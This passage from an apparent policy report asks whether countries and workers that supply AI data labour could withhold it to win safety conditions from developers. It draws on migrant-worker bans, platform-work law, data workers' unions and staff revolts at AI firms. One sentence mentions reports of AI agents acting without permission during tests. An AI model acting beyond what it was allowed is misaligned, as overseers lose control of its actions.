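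Indian data-protection law also gives the government little basis for attaching conditions to data work. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, whose detailed rules the government issued in November 2025, exempts Indian firms from most of its duties when they process foreigners' data under a contract with a foreign company. These firms are also exempt from the section that lets the government restrict transfers of data abroad. The exemption exists to protect the outsourcing trade, and it covers an Indian firm that labels images of Americans for an American developer.

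India has made more progress with platforms. Its new social security code, in force since November 2025, requires platforms in certain categories to pay 1 to 2 percent of their annual turnover into a welfare fund for gig workers, capped at 5 percent of what they pay those workers. The categories are broad enough that they might cover task platforms for data work. A platform owes the levy regardless of which developers it serves. But to collect it, the government has to know which platforms operate in the country and roughly how much they pay people, and it would need the same information before it could threaten to stop the work.

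India's IT ministry concluded in its November 2025 AI governance guidelines that the country does not need a separate AI law at present and that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should be preferred to caution. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, is setting up laboratories in smaller cities to train people in data annotation, so the state is increasing the supply of data workers. The 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. The government could have asked for a safety commitment in exchange for a benefit that large, but instead it asked the companies to serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres.

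India did obtain voluntary promises from developers at the AI summit it hosted in February 2026. Indian and foreign companies pledged to share aggregated information about how people use their models and to test them better in more languages. India probably got these promises because it has a hundred million ChatGPT users and hosted the summit, and nobody seems to have mentioned withholding workers. The pledge on languages would even create more paid work for Indian annotators and experts.

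### The Philippines

The Philippines has the best-tested controls over outsourcing firms, because many of them operate in special economic zones in return for tax breaks. During the pandemic the government let staff in zone firms work from home, but in 2022 it ordered the firms to bring them back to the office or lose the tax breaks. The industry objected, and by September of that year the government had agreed to let firms switch their registration to another agency, keep the tax breaks and have all their staff work from home. A law signed in November 2024 allows firms that stay registered in the zones to have up to half their staff work from home.

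This condition cost the firms little money and was easy for the government to check, yet the government backed down within months. A safety condition would be more demanding, since a firm would have to turn away a client over something the client did in California. But the fight over home working set the government against the whole industry, whereas a rule that affected only clients without published safety policies might hardly trouble most firms.

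Philippine privacy law has the same gap as India's. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 doesn't apply to information that a company lawfully collected from residents of other countries and sends to the Philippines for processing. Kenya's Data Protection Act has no such broad exemption for outsourced work, so Kenya probably has the strongest legal basis of the three countries for restricting the labelling of personal data.

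AI policy in the Philippines has focused on research, skills and adoption. The targets in the outsourcing industry's government-backed roadmap are mostly for jobs and revenue, including about 2.5 million workers by 2028. AI bills proposed in the Philippine Congress deal mainly with how people in the country develop and use AI. A bill that made annotation contracts depend on a foreign developer's testing would be new.

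The Philippines has nevertheless shut down an industry that sold services abroad. From 2016 it licensed companies to run online casinos for gamblers overseas, mostly in China. After police linked some of them to kidnapping, fraud and human trafficking, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. ordered them to close by the end of 2024, and Congress put the ban into law the following year. The government accepted the loss of jobs and fees. It could act quickly because each company needed a licence. Some operators split into smaller groups and carried on illegally.

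Filipinos could see the damage the casinos were doing in their own neighbourhoods and wanted the casinos gone. Outsourcing firms that label data, by contrast, are respectable employers, and any danger their work adds to is mostly abroad and in the future. An AI model would probably have to cause similarly visible harm in the Philippines before the government gave up contracts to punish its developer.

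## What have countries gained by withholding workers in the past?

The Philippines and Indonesia have often stopped their citizens from taking jobs in countries where employers had abused or killed migrants, most of them maids. Several of these deployment bans won better terms for the workers. Governments have much more rarely tried to trade workers for something unrelated to the workers' treatment. In 2021 the Philippines offered Britain and Germany more nurses in return for Covid vaccines, but neither country agreed.

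### The Philippines and Kuwait

On 19 January 2018 the Philippine labour department halted new departures to Kuwait while it investigated the deaths of seven domestic workers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Kuwait/Philippines*. It ordered a total ban on new workers on 12 February. By then the body of Joanna Demafelis, a Filipina maid, had been found in a freezer in an abandoned flat, according to SunStar's *Philippines, Kuwait sign OFW deal*.

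The Philippines wanted a treaty on how Kuwaiti households treat their domestic workers. In April, after Philippine embassy staff helped maids escape from their employers, Kuwait detained four of the staff and expelled the ambassador. The two governments still signed their *Agreement on Employment of Domestic Workers* (2018) on 11 May. It entitled workers to a day off and enough sleep, and let them deposit their passports with the embassy. According to Rappler, a Manila news site, it also provided for a 24-hour hotline and a police unit to help the embassy with rescues, the issue behind the April dispute. The Philippines let domestic workers leave for Kuwait again under guidelines it adopted in June, four months after the total ban.

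Kuwait did not fully keep its promises. According to ESCWA, the UN's commission for Western Asia, the joint committee on the agreement first met in February 2020, 21 months after the signing. The Philippines had imposed another total ban that January because another worker had died, and lifted it when the committee met.

The next dispute went badly for the Philippines. In January 2023 a Kuwaiti teenager killed his family's maid, Jullebee Ranara, and left her burned body in the desert. The Philippines stopped sending Kuwait domestic workers who had not worked abroad before. In May Kuwait retaliated by refusing new visas to all Filipinos, complaining among other things that the Philippine embassy sheltered runaway workers. Kuwait did not lift the ban until June 2024. The Philippines then agreed to send experienced domestic workers again, and seems to have won no major new concession.

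These bans applied only to new workers, so Kuwaiti households felt them slowly. If maids stay for two years on average, a three-month ban leaves a country with about an eighth fewer than it would otherwise have. A ban on data work would take effect faster, because it would stop people who are already working.

### Indonesia, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia

Indonesia stopped sending maids to Malaysia in June 2009, after a Malaysian employer had scalded and beaten a maid called Siti Hajar. Indonesia wanted its maids to have a weekly day off, control over their passports and a minimum wage. In May 2011 Malaysia agreed to the first two but not to the minimum wage, and Indonesia lifted the ban that December. In the meantime Malaysian agencies had recruited tens of thousands of Cambodians. Many of those women suffered the same abuses, and Cambodia imposed its own ban in October 2011.

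A much shorter stoppage worked better. In April 2022 Malaysia agreed to hire Indonesian maids through a single official channel and to pay them at least 1,500 ringgit (about $350) a month, but it kept using an online system that let employers bring in maids on tourist visas. In mid-July Indonesia stopped sending workers for any job, at a time when Malaysia's palm-oil plantations were severely short of labour after the pandemic. Within about two weeks Malaysia promised again to use the agreed channel, and Indonesia resumed sending workers on 1 August.

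Indonesia's halt on sending workers to Malaysia is probably the best precedent for a country that supplies AI workers. Indonesia was enforcing a promise Malaysia had made, and it could check for itself whether Malaysia was keeping it. The halt also hurt an industry that had no part in the dispute and wanted it to end.

In June 2011, Saudi Arabia beheaded Ruyati binti Satubi, an Indonesian maid convicted of killing her employer. Indonesia then announced that it would stop sending maids to Saudi Arabia from 1 August. At the start of July, before the ban took effect, the Saudis stopped issuing permits to domestic workers from Indonesia and from the Philippines, which had been demanding a minimum wage of $400 a month and eventually got it. Saudi households hired large numbers of Ethiopians until Ethiopia also banned departures in 2013. Indonesia signed an agreement with the Saudis on domestic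 workers in 2014, but after two more executions it extended its ban in 2015 to 21 countries, mostly in the Middle East. In March 2025, the Indonesian government announced plans to lift the Saudi ban, citing promises of higher pay and hundreds of thousands of jobs.

### Who paid for the bans

Much of the harm from these bans fell on people who wanted to go abroad. Human Rights Watch warned in 2018 that the Philippines' ban on sending workers to Kuwait would push Filipinas into unregulated channels, where they would be easier to abuse. Research elsewhere supports this. A 2015 study for the International Labour Organization found that when Nepal banned women from going to the Gulf, women left anyway, often through India, and took bigger risks on the way. When Indonesia's minister for migrant workers argued for ending the Saudi ban in 2025, he estimated that some 25,000 Indonesians a year were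 going there unofficially. In a 2021 comparison of bans in several Asian countries, Richa Shivakoti, Sophie Henderson and Matt Withers describe a cycle in which an outcry over abuse leads to a ban that the government later relaxes.

Economists who compared Indonesian districts before and after the Saudi ban found that it also hurt labour markets in the districts that had been sending many women to Saudi Arabia. A maid on the Philippine minimum of $400 a month who waits four months for a ban to end loses $1,600 in wages.

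Demanding higher wages for workers abroad also has drawbacks. In 2007 the Philippines doubled the minimum wage for its maids abroad from $200 to $400 a month. David McKenzie, Caroline Theoharides and Dean Yang found that employers then hired far fewer of them. Those who still found jobs earned more, which may have made up for the lost jobs. But employers plainly had alternatives, even though the Philippines is one of the biggest suppliers of maids.

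### Nurses for vaccines

In April 2020 the Philippines barred nurses and other health workers from taking jobs abroad because it needed them for the pandemic, not to gain bargaining power. It soon made exceptions and later replaced the ban with an annual cap of 5,000 (Rappler, 2021). The cap was severe, since almost 17,000 Filipino nurses had signed contracts abroad in 2019.

Britain and Germany both asked for exemptions. In February 2021 the labour secretary, Silvestre Bello, asked in return for at least 600,000 vaccine doses and the renewal of earlier agreements that protected Filipino workers, according to The Philippine Star's *Nurses for vaccines* (2021). The doses were for migrants about to leave and for those the pandemic had sent home, more than 570,000 people. The request had some connection to migrant workers, because many receiving countries had begun to require vaccination, but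 none to how British hospitals treated their nurses.

Bello seemed to be in a strong bargaining position. *Philippines offers nurses to UK in return for Covid vaccines* (Sharman, 2021) reports that Britain's National Health Service had tens of thousands of nursing vacancies and already employed 30,000 Filipinos. The 600,000 doses would have cost Britain little. At roughly $4 each they were worth $2.4 million, and they were about 0.15 percent of the more than 400 million doses it had ordered.

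Britain refused at once, with its health department saying it had no plans for a vaccine deal linked to recruiting nurses. The next day the ambassador, Daniel Pruce, said the same and added that surplus doses would go through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, according to Manila Bulletin's *UK declines Bello’s offer to deploy more nurses* (2021). Germany seems to have given no public answer.

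Something other than the price of the doses must explain Britain's refusal. Its own people were still queuing for vaccines, so sending any abroad would have been awkward for ministers. Britain had also promised not to use vaccines as "diplomatic leverage", and if it had traded doses for Filipino nurses, India could have asked for the same deal. Similarly, an AI developer might refuse a safety condition, such as publishing a test report for Kenya, even if meeting it cost very little, because conceding that suppliers of labour may set conditions could lead to many more demands.

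The offer was also unpopular at home. Senate minority leader Franklin Drilon called it a bad precedent and said that health workers were not commodities (Senate of the Philippines' *Drilon hits DOLE's 'nurses for vaccines' policy* (2021)). A nurses' union said it was disgusted, although nurses had been campaigning against the restrictions. The health department complained that nobody had consulted it (GMA News' *DOH*). President Duterte's spokesman defended the offer, saying that more vaccine was better than less. Two days after the offer became public, the foreign secretary, Teodoro Locsin, denied that it existed, writing "No one is asking for a trade," while Bello was telling reporters that the British wanted more time to decide (Punay, Suerte Felipe and Porcalla's *Locsin* (2021)). British officials following the Manila press that week would have had little reason to think the Philippines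 would hold out.

In April 2021 the Philippine agency that processes overseas workers said it would wait for a new labour agreement with Britain before considering an exemption from the cap on nurses leaving. On 10 May the labour secretary, Silvestre Bello, announced that he had approved the exemption. He expected Britain to take 2,000 to 3,000 health workers a month, according to BusinessMirror's *DOLE officially exempts UK from PHL deployment cap on nurses* (2021). *Gov't approves UK exemption from nurses ban* reports that by then he was asking only that Britain vaccinate the nurses before they left, and that he approved the exemption after the embassy replied to this request. Two shots each for 3,000 nurses a month would come to 72,000 doses a year, about an eighth of what he first asked for, and Britain already had good reason to vaccinate its own hospital staff.

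Bello's public explanations gave away whatever bargaining strength the Philippines had left. He said the country had about 800,000 registered nurses and an "oversupply". By January 2022, the deployment cap was 7,000 and Britain was still exempt. Bello attributed the exemption to "fortune", without mentioning vaccines, and said Britain had asked before the Philippines began to worry about a shortage (GMA News' *UK exempted from deployment cap of health workers, says Bello*).

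The two governments signed their labour agreement in October 2021. Bello described it as a condition of the exemption, although he had announced the exemption five months earlier. The agreement covers recruitment and workers' rights and sets up a joint committee to oversee it, according to a UK government summary (2021). Manila therefore got the part of its request that concerned the workers.

The Philippines also got vaccines, but apparently not in exchange for nurses. In July 2021 Britain gave it 415,000 of the up to four million doses it was sharing among 13 countries (UK government's *UK begins donating millions of COVID-19 vaccines to countries overseas*). Cambodia, which sends Britain few nurses, got the same number, as did Vietnam. In October Germany sent the Philippines a first batch of 844,800 doses through COVAX, the channel Britain had preferred to trading doses for nurses. In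 June 2022 the Philippines signed a memorandum that made it easier for health workers to go to Germany.

The British nursing regulator's register suggests that the threat would have hurt Britain if Manila had stood firm, but not very much. In the year to March 2022, the number of Philippine-trained staff on the register rose by about 5,400, to 41,090 (NMC, 2022). Without that increase, the whole register would have grown by 2.9 percent instead of 3.6 percent, a noticeable difference for a health service so short of staff. But the number trained in India rose by about 9,600 in the same year, and by September 2023 India had overtaken the Philippines as the largest foreign source.

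The shortage did not last either, so if Manila had waited, it would have been bargaining with a country that wanted fewer nurses. In 2024–25, the number of newly registered nurses and midwives from the Philippines fell by 47.6 percent, as foreign recruitment dropped overall (NMC's *Record number of nurses, midwives and nursing associates*).

### How data workers and researchers compare

| Case | Does the state register departures? | Other party | Acute shortage? | Is the demand about the workers? | Result |
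|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait, 2018 | Yes | Government | No clear sign | Yes | Agreement in three months, weakly kept |
| Kuwait, 2023 | Yes | Government | No clear sign | Yes | Retaliation, few gains |
| Malaysia, 2022 | Yes | Government | Yes | Yes | Promise renewed in about two weeks |
| Britain, 2021 | Yes | Government | Yes | Mostly not | No vaccine deal, later a labour agreement |
| Data work for a developer | Only through outsourcing firms, if at all | Company | Briefly, at some stages of training | No | Untried |
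| AI researchers abroad | Rarely, since many leave as students | Company | Yes, for a few | No | Untried |

The Philippines could enforce a cap because nobody may legally leave for a job abroad without an exit clearance. When departures reached the limit of 6,500 in late 2021, the POEA, which issued the clearances, stopped processing new ones. Rappler cites a union's estimate that the cap had kept at least 4,000 nurses at home by June of that year. Annotators who log in to a task platform need no clearance, and neither do future AI researchers who leave as students. The government therefore has much less control over either group than over maids or nurses.

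Governments are easier to bargain with than companies in some ways. Kuwait could set up a police unit and change the rules for every household at once, whereas OpenAI can't make promises for Google. But governments can also retaliate in ways that companies can't, as Kuwait did with visas. A developer that disliked a condition would have to move its work elsewhere or ask Washington to retaliate for it. A company also has no COVAX policy to defend, and it regularly negotiates different terms with different suppliers, so it may object less than Britain did to giving one supplier special terms.

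Malaysia's acute worker shortage helped Indonesia, but Britain's didn't help the Philippines much, so a shortage alone is not enough for a supplier to gain much by withholding workers. AI developers would come closest to Malaysia's position during the weeks when a training run is waiting for specialists, but most supplier governments wouldn't know when that was happening.

What a country demands seems to matter most. Every clear success in these cases concerned the treatment of the workers. When the Philippines kept maids away from Kuwait, it protected at least some of them even if Kuwait conceded nothing, so the threat was believable. Keeping nurses at home did not in itself provide vaccines, and keeping labellers away from a developer would not make its models safer. The developer knows this, so the threat is less believable. Voters also understand a ban that follows a murder, and will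 put up with lost wages for a while. They were much less willing to see nurses traded for vaccines, even though the country badly needed them, and a bargain over model testing would be even harder to explain.

A government using this record would therefore do best to start with a demand about the work itself. One such demand is Sajjad's proposed ban on non-disclosure agreements that silence data workers. The ban would be a labour protection, and workers who could talk freely would also give the supplier country some of the information it would need to check compliance with a stricter condition later.

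## Could supplier countries or the workers themselves act together?

If several supplier countries acted together, a developer would have fewer other places to send its work. By the elasticity formula used earlier, countries that raised their prices together would lose far less work than a country that did so alone. But when some countries withhold their workers, any country that keeps supplying workers can pick up the diverted work, which tempts members of the coalition to keep supplying too.

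### Two countries and one developer

Suppose two countries do all of a developer's data work, and the developer can easily switch between them. Each country gains $100 million a year from the work, beyond what its workers could earn in other jobs. Each would gain $60 million if the developer accepted a safety condition. If both stop work, the developer accepts the condition after about five weeks, and the stoppage costs each country roughly $10 million. If only one stops, the other takes over its work and the developer concedes nothing.

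| Gain or loss, $ million | B stops work | B keeps selling |
|---|---|---|
| A stops work | A +50, B +50 | A −100, B +100 |
| A keeps selling | A +100, B −100 | A 0, B 0 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, A does better by selling whether or not B sells. If B doesn't sell, A gets $100 million by selling instead of $50 million by holding back. If B sells, A gets nothing by selling but loses $100 million by holding back. B is in the same position, so both keep selling and get nothing, although each could have had $50 million if neither had sold.

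If each country valued the condition at $150 million, stopping together would bring each $140 million, and neither would want to carry on alone for $100 million. But a government that stopped alone would still lose $100 million, so it would need to know that the other would stop too. A treaty could help by taking effect only once countries with most of the work had ratified it.

Repeated bargaining can also hold a coalition together. Suppose the countries make the same demand before every major release, and cooperation ends for good once any country defects. A defector gains an extra $50 million now but loses $50 million at every later release. Staying loyal is worthwhile only if each release counts for at least half as much as the one before. A government that gives the next release 80 percent of the weight of this one would therefore stay loyal. If it also thought there was only a 60 percent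 chance that the developer would still need its workers by then, the weight would fall to 48 percent and it would do better to defect. The prospect of automation therefore weakens a coalition before any workers are replaced.

Members would also struggle to catch one another cheating. If Filipinos kept working through borrowed Canadian accounts, Kenya couldn't easily tell whether the Philippine government had broken the agreement or merely failed to enforce it. And countries outside the coalition would get the safer model without giving up any work.

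A real coalition of India, Kenya and the Philippines would be weaker than the one in the table, because developers could still turn to American workers and AI-generated labels. Its best chance would be a short stoppage during the few weeks when a delay would hurt a developer most. Other countries couldn't train replacements for all three at once, so the coalition would have to hold only for those weeks. But a country that defected would probably keep the contracts it took over, so it would gain more than a few weeks of extra work.

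### Labour-sending states

The Colombo Process has been a forum for Asian countries that send workers abroad since 2003. Its members share experience and consult on problems that their workers face, according to IOM, the UN's migration agency. India, the Philippines, Bangladesh and Pakistan belong, but Kenya doesn't. The forum has working groups on subjects such as recruitment, remittances and the recognition of skills. A typical product is IOM's *Empowering migrant workers with adequate access to information and inclusive services* (2024), which recommends ways for members to prepare people to go abroad and support them when they return. Migration Policy Institute's *Labour Migration from Colombo Process Countries* found that members had made real progress on legislation since 2005, but that poor implementation was undermining it.

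The Abu Dhabi Dialogue also includes countries that receive migrant workers. India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Multilateral Co-operation* describes it as voluntary and non-binding, and lists the six Gulf states and Malaysia alongside the Colombo Process members. In January 2008, Gulf and Asian labour ministers agreed to draw up a plan within three months against illegal recruitment and exploitation, according to Dawn's *Gulf Asian states to combat labour abuse*. Sending countries can raise complaints in the Dialogue, but they can hardly use it to plan a joint halt to sending workers when the receiving countries are present.

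Neither forum seems to have produced a common minimum wage or a coordinated ban. In September 2020 one member, India, openly undercut the others. It lowered the minimum wages it sets for citizens recruited to the Gulf by 30 to 50 percent, IndiaSpend reports. The new minimum for a domestic worker in Kuwait was $196 a month, less than half the $400 that the Philippines was demanding for its own. Indian officials reasoned that employers were turning to cheaper workers from Bangladesh and Pakistan. *Minimum Referral Wages* (2023), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, says the lower rates lasted until July 2021 and protected Indians' jobs during the pandemic. These countries had been consulting one another for 17 years, and their interests were much closer on migrant labor than they are on AI, but India still cut its minimum wages when jobs were at risk.

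### The convention on platform work

Countries can also act together through the International Labour Organization (ILO), by setting a common minimum standard that doesn't require anyone to stop supplying labour. On 12 June 2026, the ILO's annual conference voted 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, to adopt Convention No. 193, the first treaty to set binding standards for platform work. The convention covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026).

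Countries that ratify the convention must make sure that platforms pay workers on time and explain how automated systems affect their work. If a platform suspends workers or refuses to pay them, they can ask for a written explanation and a review involving a person. All platform workers get the right to organise, whether or not they count as employees. The convention doesn't presume that they are employees, as Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026) explains, and leaves each country to classify them according to the facts of the work. Delegates ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with more detailed guidance.

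If most supplier countries ratified, a platform would gain less by moving from Manila to Lagos. That would remove one source of competition between the countries, although platforms could still move for lower wages. These duties don't cover how a developer tests or releases a model.

Supplier countries didn't vote as a bloc on the ILO's gig-work convention. Indonesia voted in favour and Bangladesh abstained. Each country's two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate vote separately. Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India's labour laws* reports that India's employers and workers supported the convention while its government abstained, having argued that early commitments could constrain a fast-changing industry. The United States, the largest buyer of data work, voted against the convention and is therefore unlikely to ratify it. An American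 delegate objected to binding rules in fast-evolving parts of the economy, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*.

The Philippines has been more active. One of its labour officials became chair of the committee that negotiated the text in 2025, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines cleared from global labor review as it leads platform economy standards* (2025). A network of Filipino outsourcing workers called the outcome a historic victory in Bulatlat's *Labor group urges PHL ratification of ILO convention* (2026). The country presumably hadn't ratified the convention by July, when the labour secretary was asking platforms for their views on the "proposed ratification", although SunStar's *DOLE, digital platforms address evolving needs of workers* (2026) implies at one point that it had.

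Other countries may take years to ratify. Kenya has still not ratified the ILO's 2019 convention on violence and harassment at work, although President Ruto told his labour minister to take charge of it in 2025 (The Standard, *Trade unions demand timeline for ratification of ILO convention on workplace harassment*). In Nigeria, union leaders are campaigning for the platform convention and warn of workers accepting lower and lower rates (Nigerian Tribune, *ITUC-Africa, NLC, TUC, GIZ push for Nigeria's ratification of ILO C193*). Even after a country ratifies, the ILO can investigate complaints but cannot directly enforce the convention.

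Governments needed two rounds of negotiation to agree on a minimum standard that protects their own citizens, even though most could support it without giving up much. A treaty to withhold data work as leverage over model testing would require them to give up much more, and the United States would openly oppose it.

### Data workers' own organisations

Workers can organise across borders without waiting for their governments. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. In *Data Workers Organizing*, Mathenge, one of the union's founders, calls for living wages, transparent pay, training and industry-wide labour standards.

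The best-known result of moderators' organising in Kenya is a set of lawsuits against Meta, which are still undecided. Researchers and union members, writing together, say the moderators' union has had limited impact because workers on short contracts are easy to drop and outsourcing firms face less pressure over their reputation than technology companies do.

The Data Labelers Association, also Kenyan, reportedly had 339 members a week after it started in January 2025. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that it campaigns for better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Bot Populi reports that it accepts data workers of any nationality and has formed alliances with drivers and delivery workers. Open membership could matter when work moves, as Meta's moderation did from Nairobi to Accra. An association with members in both cities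 could in principle make the same demands of the new contractor.

Joan Kinyua, its president, told the AI Now Institute that naming companies publicly has worked where the law has not, because companies dislike bad publicity for their products. But this can also put workers' jobs at risk. In the smart-glasses affair, workers' accounts embarrassed Meta, and more than 1,100 people in Nairobi then lost their jobs.

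The Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators began in Nairobi in April 2025 with backing from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions. Its members come from countries including Kenya, Ghana, the Philippines, Turkey and Poland. They want technology companies to take responsibility for conditions at their contractors, including pay, job security and psychological support. In 2022, UNI signed an agreement with the outsourcing company Teleperformance on the right to form unions. The alliance doesn't appear to have won anything comparable from a frontier developer.

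None of these organisations seems to have publicly demanded measures against catastrophic risk, such as tests for dangerous capabilities or rules for pausing development. People who are unsure of next month's pay have more urgent demands. But some of their concerns are closely related. Kinyua wants to know whom she is working for and whether the technology is meant to help people, and workers who knew that could also warn others about a dangerous project.

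A work stoppage might be cheap to fund. Replacing a month's pay for a thousand labellers who earn about $230 a month, as some workers in Nairobi have, would cost $230,000. For a thousand specialists who work six hours a week at $85 an hour, it would cost about $2.2 million. A foreign union or a foundation could afford either amount, and both are far less than the $200 million that a month's delay would cost a developer in the earlier example.

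Even with enough money, the workers would have to know that they were working on the same model when the developer needed them most, and the firms that hire them seldom tell them. In the United States, workers who are independent contractors could also break antitrust law by acting together. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that self-employed lawyers in Washington, D.C., had done so by refusing court-appointed cases until their fees rose. Courts might be more sympathetic to a boycott over safety, but few contractors would want to be the first to find out.

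### Getting contracts through European law

Some moderators have used European privacy law to obtain documents that their employers had never given them. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux et al., 2026) describes requests by five workers in Kenya and Nigeria, three of whom had worked for Teleperformance and two for Sama. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The workers argued that the law also applied to their jobs in Africa because Teleperformance has its headquarters in Paris and Sama has an office in the Netherlands.

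Both companies first replied that Kenyan law governed the matter. After the workers insisted, each company handed over some documents. Teleperformance made them use an online form that allowed no follow-up, and once sent a broken link. The exchanges lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Four of the five workers received a contract or appointment letter, and the two Sama workers also received their non-disclosure agreements.

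The documents show why organising is hard. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year each time, then for a single week. The non-disclosure agreements treated information about employees and the company's operations as confidential, so a worker who told a union organiser about her hours could have been in breach. The agreements bound workers for five years after they left and let Sama seek court orders against them.

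This method gives workers evidence for a labour dispute, but it wouldn't tell them much about a developer's safety practices. The law covers only data about the person who asks, so a labeller could obtain her performance record but not the results of a model's tests. The method worked because European regulators can fine companies with business in Europe. That supports the earlier point that a government gains more influence from access to a large market than from its supply of workers.

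### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes extending collective bargaining to everyone whose information goes into AI. Journalists, researchers, artists, online communities and data workers would pool their information and appoint trusted organisations to negotiate with developers. Information costs little to copy, so competing individual sellers drive its price towards zero. A large pool with one negotiator could charge for it and set other terms. The terms the paper suggests include reporting duties and limits on how developers use the information, which would be quite close to safety conditions.

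Vincent and colleagues see competition law as perhaps the main obstacle, since regulators might treat such a pool as a cartel. They ask governments to state clearly that the pool would be legal. They concede in a footnote that collective action by labour could create an unhealthy cartel.

They argue that bargaining would reduce catastrophic risk. In their view, if information markets fail, wealth and power will concentrate in very few hands, and the winners will tend to be those who put safety aside to get ahead. Bargaining would keep more actors in business, so those who kept to safe practices would be less likely to be driven out. The argument is plausible but indirect, because many competing developers might also neglect safety for fear of falling behind. A pool that negotiated only for payment would do little to slow developers down.

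Developers have already copied most existing text, so a pool would have more power over new information. Data workers could contribute little of it because their clients usually own the labels they produce.

Vincent and colleagues also point out that outsiders can test a model properly only with information it has not already seen. This part of their argument may be more useful to a supplier country, because its doctors, lawyers and linguists could write a private set of questions and use it to check each new model. They wouldn't need the developer's permission to test a model it sells to the public, but they would have to take care that the developer didn't keep the questions.

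### When developers' staff threaten to leave

Employees have forced a frontier developer to reverse a major decision within days. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Both men were back by 22 November, and only one of the directors who had dismissed Altman kept his seat.

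The threat had nearly every advantage that a supplier country's threat would lack. OpenAI couldn't have replaced nine-tenths of its staff, and the employees all worked for one company and could organise over a weekend. Microsoft had promised them jobs, so they would have lost little by leaving. They could also see at once whether the board had complied. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

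But OpenAI's staff didn't ask for more safety. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive, said the board had not dismissed Sam Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors, but the staff showed that it could not easily dismiss an executive they supported. A future board that wanted to halt a release against its staff's wishes would have to take that into account.

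Employees have also acted over how companies use AI. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analysed drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The signatories were under 5 percent of the workforce, but the contract was small, so Google lost little by giving it up. Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025, long after the pressure had faded.

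In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation, and to stop using agreements that forbade criticism. OpenAI had already promised to drop terms under which departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign such an agreement. California's Senate Bill 53 later gave some employees legal protection when they report catastrophic risks. Kenya's data labellers made the same complaint about secrecy, with less success.

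More than 1,100 employees of AI firms had signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared in July 2026. Its title refers to the speed of frontier development, so it is much closer to a pause rule than anything data workers have demanded. But signing a letter doesn't withdraw anyone's labor, and 1,100 people spread over several companies are a much weaker threat than nine-tenths of one company's staff. The letter's effect is also hard to separate from that of reports, published the same month, of AI agents acting without permission during tests, because either could have made executives more cautious.

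A stronger version would be a conditional pledge, in which employees promise to stop work on a training run if, say, half of their colleagues promise the same, so that nobody would risk their job alone. A pledge at only one developer would still be open to the objection that rivals would carry on, so it would probably have to take effect at several companies together.

Individual resignations may even make matters worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, which then hears fewer complaints. Two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling highly capable AI left in May 2024. One, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI then broke up the team.

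### Which group has the most power?

| Group | How hard to replace | How easily it can act together | Interest in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several supplier countries | Harder than one country, but developers have American workers and AI labels | Poorly, since each gains from the others' stoppage | Some, but jobs and investment come first |
| Data workers | Easy for general annotation, harder for specialists | Poorly, because of short contracts and secrecy | Mostly pay, health and openness |
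| Developers' own staff | Very hard if most leave together | Easily within one company, less so across several | Strong for some, but shares and loyalty pull the other way |

Employees hold this power themselves, and a home government would gain little by working against them. Talent-flow data suggest that many of the most valuable of them came from China or India, but the people who signed the November 2023 letter at OpenAI did so as employees, whatever their nationality. Employees still on temporary visas have the most to lose by resigning, because an H-1B holder who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change status or leave the United States.

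A supplier country could make it easier for its citizens to leave a developer over safety. If India offered well-paid posts at a public testing body to any citizen who did so, a researcher on a visa would have another job to go to. India would gain people who know how to test frontier models. It would not need an exit ban or an agreement with other countries, but it would have no control over whether anyone left.
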